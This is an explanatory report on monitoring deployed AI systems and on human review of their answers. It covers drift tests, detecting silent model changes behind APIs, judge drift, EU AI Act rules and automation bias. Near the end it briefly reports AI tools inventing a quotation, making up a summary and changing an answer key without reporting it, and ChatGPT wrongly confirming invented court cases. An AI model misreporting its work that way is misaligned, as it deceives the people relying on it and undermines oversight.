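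*Sequential tests* let an operator look at the results after every answer and stop at any time. One type works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is still good enough. Suppose the operator accepts an error rate of up to 10%. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after every wrong answer and by 0.8 after every right one. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an operator who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs.

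Each error multiplies the score by 2.8, so three errors in the first three answers would bring it to about 22, above the alarm threshold of 20. If the error rate rises to 30%, the alarm typically comes after about 20 checked answers, and at 20% after about 110. But the score usually shrinks while the system works well, which delays later alarms. After 100 answers with 10 errors, detecting a rise to 30% would take about 84 more answers instead of 20. To reduce this delay, the operator can adapt the multipliers to recent results or start a new test every month, dividing the 5% false-alarm allowance among the tests.

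Li's version, which adapts its bets, raised false alarms in only 3% of the runs without a change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes related methods that give a range for the accuracy itself, one that stays valid whenever the operator stops. But such methods can't shorten the wait for labels. A lender may not find out for a year whether a borrower will repay, and until then can only monitor substitutes.

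The test also needs a definition of harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore changes that don't lower performance much, and tests for a significant rise in a chosen loss, such as the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly compares the average loss since release with the loss under reference conditions.

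*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends this kind of test to models that keep learning during use. It uses the model's uncertainty in place of labels, so continuous monitoring takes little effort. But the proof by Garg and colleagues still applies, so the test can miss a shift that makes the model wrong without making it less certain.

### Changes to the model behind an interface

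A company that uses a model through a provider's API may not know when the provider changes the model or how it runs. The provider could switch to a new version, a lower-precision number format or different hardware, and a confidence cut-off set for the old system may no longer be suitable.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a method for detecting changes to a model. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 using a set of 100 exam questions.

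Researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None affected the 19 OpenAI services in the study. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

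*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the output alone. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. At a temperature of 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

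Neither check shows whether a change does any harm. For that, the operator has to rerun the reference questions and compare the results in pairs, as before release. The checks can also miss a change in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's programming assistant in March and April 2026:

- The company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
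- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
- A new instruction told the model to keep its replies short.

The API was unaffected, so sending "x" to it would not have revealed the problem. The company's own tests didn't at first reproduce the problems users reported. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. An operator should therefore run the reference questions through the finished product, including in long and resumed sessions, and repeat them after every change to the prompt.

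### Changes to the judge

When a language model judges a product's answers, a fall in the scores may mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has changed. Li separates the two causes with *anchors*, a fixed set of 200 old answers that people have already scored. After every five new answers, the current judge scores one anchor. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed.

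In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. No run attributed the change to the product, but this was partly guaranteed because the new judge gave higher scores and the main monitor reacted only to falling ones. In a harder test, a stricter prompt made the judge give lower scores. With a rule that allowed the anchors an extra 300 answers to detect the change, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

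The anchors have to trigger an alarm faster than the main monitor does. When Li used only 50 anchors and marked one after every 20 answers, most changes of judge in a simulated test were mistaken for a decline in the product. The method also attributes both alarms to the judge whenever they sound close together, so an operator can detect a simultaneous decline in the product only by marking some new answers by hand.

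### A safety classifier under simulated drift

Changing a model can also break tools that read its activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested a classifier that uses a language model's embeddings to label online comments as toxic or safe. They trained it on one set of embeddings, then altered the embeddings of the test comments to simulate an update to the language model. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about chance, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who used mean confidence to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by 21 points.

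The study attributes this collapse to a tiny change, a turn of about 1 degree in the direction of the embeddings. Its own appendix contradicts that for the main type of noise. Each embedding has a length of 1, and the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of its 896 numbers. The noise therefore has a typical length of

0.02 × √896 = 0.60

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.60. It isn't surprising that a classifier fails after such a large change.

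The researchers also tried two other kinds of drift, for which a setting of 0.02 does mean a turn of 1 to 2 degrees. They report that all three kinds reduced AUROC to around 0.5 at the highest settings. For one of them, this result is hard to reconcile with its formula in the appendix, which adds the same small vector to every embedding. That should shift every comment's score by nearly the same amount, leaving the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, almost unchanged.

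Other figures in the study are also inconsistent. The study reports that 72% of errors were confident, but also that 48.3% of all comments were labeled wrongly and 38.4% were labeled wrongly with confidence, which would make 79% of errors confident. A comparison of two models elsewhere in the paper gives 35% and 42%. The claim that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings harder to classify is also based on that comparison. But the untuned model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one had 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result equally well.

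Sahoo and colleagues warn that their simulated drift may not resemble a real update, so their study is weak evidence about how often updates break classifiers. It does illustrate the boundary effect described earlier, which can keep confidence high after a classifier has stopped working.

Monitoring could catch the failure by testing for a change in confidence scores. The researchers also conclude that standard monitoring would miss it, but this is true only of a monitor that raises an alarm when confidence looks low. With two labels, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so chance would move the mean over 2,000 comments by only about 1 point, and any reasonable two-sample test on the scores would detect a fall of 12 points. The test wouldn't show how far accuracy had fallen, but it would give the operator a reason to label some comments and find out. The researchers' main advice, to retrain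 and retest the classifier for each new model version, as with a probe, is sensible even without their results.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 72, providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The article does not prescribe a test, sample size or error limit. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents.

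The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, has since amended the Act. According to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), it postpones the high-risk obligations for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, a timeline of the law, lists the monitoring requirement as in force since 2 August 2026. Providers should take legal advice before assuming that the postponement covers their monitoring plan. Guidelines on monitoring high-risk systems after release are planned, according to a list on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents.

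The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes problems and open questions but sets no requirements. It is based on a literature review and three workshops with practitioners, who repeatedly asked for guidance on which monitoring methods to use.

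## Checks by people

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to decide escalated cases or grade a sample of answers. They work only if that person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Reading an answer closely is rarely enough, since Pandey and colleagues found almost no visible difference between confident answers that were right and those that were wrong. Reviewers also need information that the answer doesn't contain, such as their own knowledge, a source or a second opinion.

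### What people can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers by reading them. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

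In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models normally give. The table compares how well the two kinds of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones:

| AUROC | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' output layers therefore held useful information that was missing from the explanations. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The overestimate may be a different size in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right.

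The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, and the shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted answers with longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A reviewer who asks the model to explain its answer may therefore gain confidence without learning anything about whether the answer is right.

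### When advice replaces "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can still stop a silent failure by saying that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. They could decline to answer any question.

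In one experiment with 310 people, those who could ask an AI model for advice declined to answer 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for those without AI. Among all participants who were not paid for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

The researchers picked details that web pages rarely mention, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on one. The drop to 9.2% therefore doesn't measure how AI advice affects accuracy in general. But people did fail to notice bad advice, and some gave up answers they would have got right. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same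 extent when the advice is usually good. Answering more often would be sensible in that case.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one of these experiments, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% of all questions right. With AI, they declined 8% and got 16% right. Over six questions, they lost an average of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. People who saw the AI's advice without asking for it behaved much like those who requested it.

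### Overlooked errors in older and newer models

The concern that people overlook more errors as models improve goes back to earlier systems. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more right answers than the early ones, but also more wrong answers, because they rarely declined to answer and no longer produced the obvious nonsense that had made earlier failures easy to spot.

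The researchers then asked people to judge whether the models' outputs were right. The only questions on which people rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to those questions. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have done better.

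These results are now partly out of date. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but such examples can't show how common the failures are. One of the study's main measures is nearly the same as the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which is only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer models can evidently avoid giving wrong answers in place of refusals, but some still often give them, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which has a much higher rate.

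The people checking show less sign of progress. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts reviewed the judge's outputs after researchers planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

### Automation bias and rare errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most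 experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given wrong advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

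People are also worse at catching errors when errors are rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews earlier experiments and reports that people monitor highly reliable systems less carefully. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* connects this to distribution shift. A system that is usually right may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case, and a busy clinician has little reason to question it.

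Part of this loss of vigilance is a reasonable response to the numbers. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 answers with the experts' rates from *EduPanel*, catching 44% of errors and objecting to 10% of right answers:

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors caught | Right answers questioned | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 132 | 70 | 65% |
| 20 | 9 | 98 | 8% |

With 20 errors, about eleven in twelve objections are mistaken, and a reviewer who sees this will probably object less often. If a shift then raises the error rate to 30%, the reviewer will at first keep the habits formed when it was 2%. Telling reviewers to stay alert does not change these numbers, so how a company organises the review matters more.

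### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's can limit automation bias. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries shown alongside customer reviews and found that the summaries influenced people most when they saw them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

The experts in *EduPanel* also gave their own ratings before seeing the AI's output. They revised 21% of their ratings when the output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Rating first therefore protected them from most of the errors, but they also seldom acted on correct advice.

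This protection is weaker when reviewers are unsure of themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Reviewers are likely to be unsure in unfamiliar conditions.

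People are also poor at deciding which side of a disagreement is right. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions and then saw a GPT model's advice. Whether the advice was right made no significant difference to how much weight they gave it. A disagreement should therefore lead to a further check, such as looking up the answer or asking a second person, rather than being left to the same reviewer.

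Having reviewers answer first takes as long as doing the task without AI, and it helps only on questions they can answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and a majority vote of the people was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%.

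### Checking claims against a source

A source can give a reviewer knowledge they lack. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

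Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves, because people then relied less on the wrong answer than they did without an explanation. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so reviewers can't count on finding one.

Links help only if people open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely did. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. These self-reports don't show how thoroughly people checked or how many errors they found.

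A company that depends on source checks should therefore make them a separate step. The reviewer lists the claims the decision depends on, opens a source for each, and records the source's date and the passage that supports the claim.

### Sending only low-confidence cases to people

Many systems send only low-confidence answers to human reviewers. Silent failures are usually counted as errors made with at least 80% confidence, so reviewers who see only answers below that level will never see one. Raising the cut-off to 95% would let them see errors with confidence between 80% and 95%, but none above. No practical cut-off would help with a model like Apple's, whose stated confidence is nearly always close to 99%.

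Low-confidence review can also disappoint on the cases it does select. When Xu and colleagues let people decide the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. The researchers attribute the small gain partly to the model's confidence, which was similar for right and wrong answers. Their own figures suggest another reason. On a set of especially low-confidence questions, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people working without help only 28.4%. The confidence score had found hard questions, but they were hard for people too. The change in accuracy from sending cases to people is

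share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on them − the model's accuracy on them)

which is negative when the model does better on those cases.

Showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy on these questions to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The researchers also had the model split each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not help people detect deception. Specialists might gain more from either kind of help than people recruited online did.

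The best cut-off is also much lower when reviewers miss many errors. For the insurer in the earlier example, it was 0.90 with perfect reviewers. If reviewers catch only 44% of errors, reviewing a wrong answer saves 0.44 × €40 = €17.60 on average. A €4 review then pays for itself only when the probability of an error is above 4 ÷ 17.60 = 23%, so the cut-off drops to 0.77. Including the cost of mistaken objections would lower it further.

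### Random review of high-confidence cases

Only a review that includes confident answers can find silent failures. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers a day, 900 of them with high confidence, and 2% of those 900 are wrong. That makes 18 silent failures a day. A reviewer who checks 50 of the 900 at random will come across

50 × 0.02 = 1 error a day

on average, and the other 17 will reach users. On more than a third of days, the sample will contain no error at all. If each check takes five minutes, the 50 checks fill about four hours. Checking all 900 would take 75 hours, or the full working day of nine or ten people.

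Those figures are for a perfect reviewer. With the rates from *EduPanel*, the same reviewer would catch one error every two or three days and question roughly five correct answers every day.

Random review therefore removes very few silent failures. Its main use is to show when they become more common, provided someone verifies the reviewer's objections. Suppose a shift raises the error rate among confident answers from 2% to 10%:

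| Per day, out of 50 checked | 2% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the sample | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Errors caught | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Right answers questioned | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| All objections | 5.3 | 6.7 |

The total number of objections hardly changes, so a manager who counted only objections would probably miss the shift, but the number of confirmed errors rises fivefold. Checking each objection against a source adds only five to seven checks a day.

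The company can measure the catch rate itself by mixing known errors into the queue, as *EduPanel* did. With five planted errors a day, it would have 100 after 20 working days, enough to estimate a catch rate of 44% to within about 10 percentage points. It can then estimate how many real errors the sample contained by dividing the number of confirmed real errors by the catch rate. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which may help reviewers stay attentive. They have to resemble the system's real errors, or the measured catch rate will be too high, and the company must keep them from reaching users.

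Reviewers can find more errors with the same effort if the company selects some confident answers using criteria such as differing from another model's answer or the harm a mistake would do. The company should also keep reviewing a random sample, because these criteria may miss a new kind of failure.

### Showing uncertainty in words or numbers

A system can also show its uncertainty to the person who uses the answer. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. The researchers then kept only the confidence estimates from cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, to simulate a system that matches them by design. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers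 from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Honest warnings helped people see which answers to doubt but did not give them the right ones. Such warnings need to come with a next step, such as a source to consult or an expert to ask.

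Some evidence suggests that showing people the system's confidence directly helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), doing so led people to rely less on the AI when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence changed little.

But if the display is based on the model's own confidence, a silent failure will appear as "I am sure" or "96%", which could make people even less likely to check it. The rating needs to come from a signal that can differ from the model's confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal in a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, calculated from the average of three models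 from other families.

That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. It had also seen a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, so the trial can't show how much the individual ratings contributed. Like any comparison between models, the method also misses mistakes that all the models share.

None of these studies directly compared words with numbers. Words are easy to understand but imprecise, and a number is useful only if it matches the system's recent accuracy. A company could show a label such as "usually reliable" alongside the percentage of recently checked answers with that label that were correct.

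### Checks that failed and checks that worked

There is less evidence from practice than from experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of computer programs, not language models, that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians overruled most of the wrong diagnoses but accepted a quarter, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

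Doctors don't always follow AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's assessments, but the comparison didn't test how they reacted when an assessment was wrong.

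In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case before a federal court in New York, a lawyer submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. This check failed because it relied on the system that had made the error. The airline's lawyers caught the error when they searched an independent source for the decisions and could not find them. The judge fined the two lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000.

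*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six language models misjudge an author's age, lists several similar errors made by the AI tools used in its analysis. They included an invented quotation, a made-up summary of a code review and changes to the answer key that the tool had not reported. Manual checks caught these errors before publication, but the list can't show how many others the checks missed.

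### What rules on human oversight ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems as well as monitoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed the oversight requirement, along with other obligations, for uses such as hiring and credit.

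In the trial in Pakistan, physicians trained to evaluate AI output still did worse with bad advice, which suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. The Act comes closer to requiring an effective check for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation can assign a reviewer to every decision without knowing how many errors that reviewer would notice.
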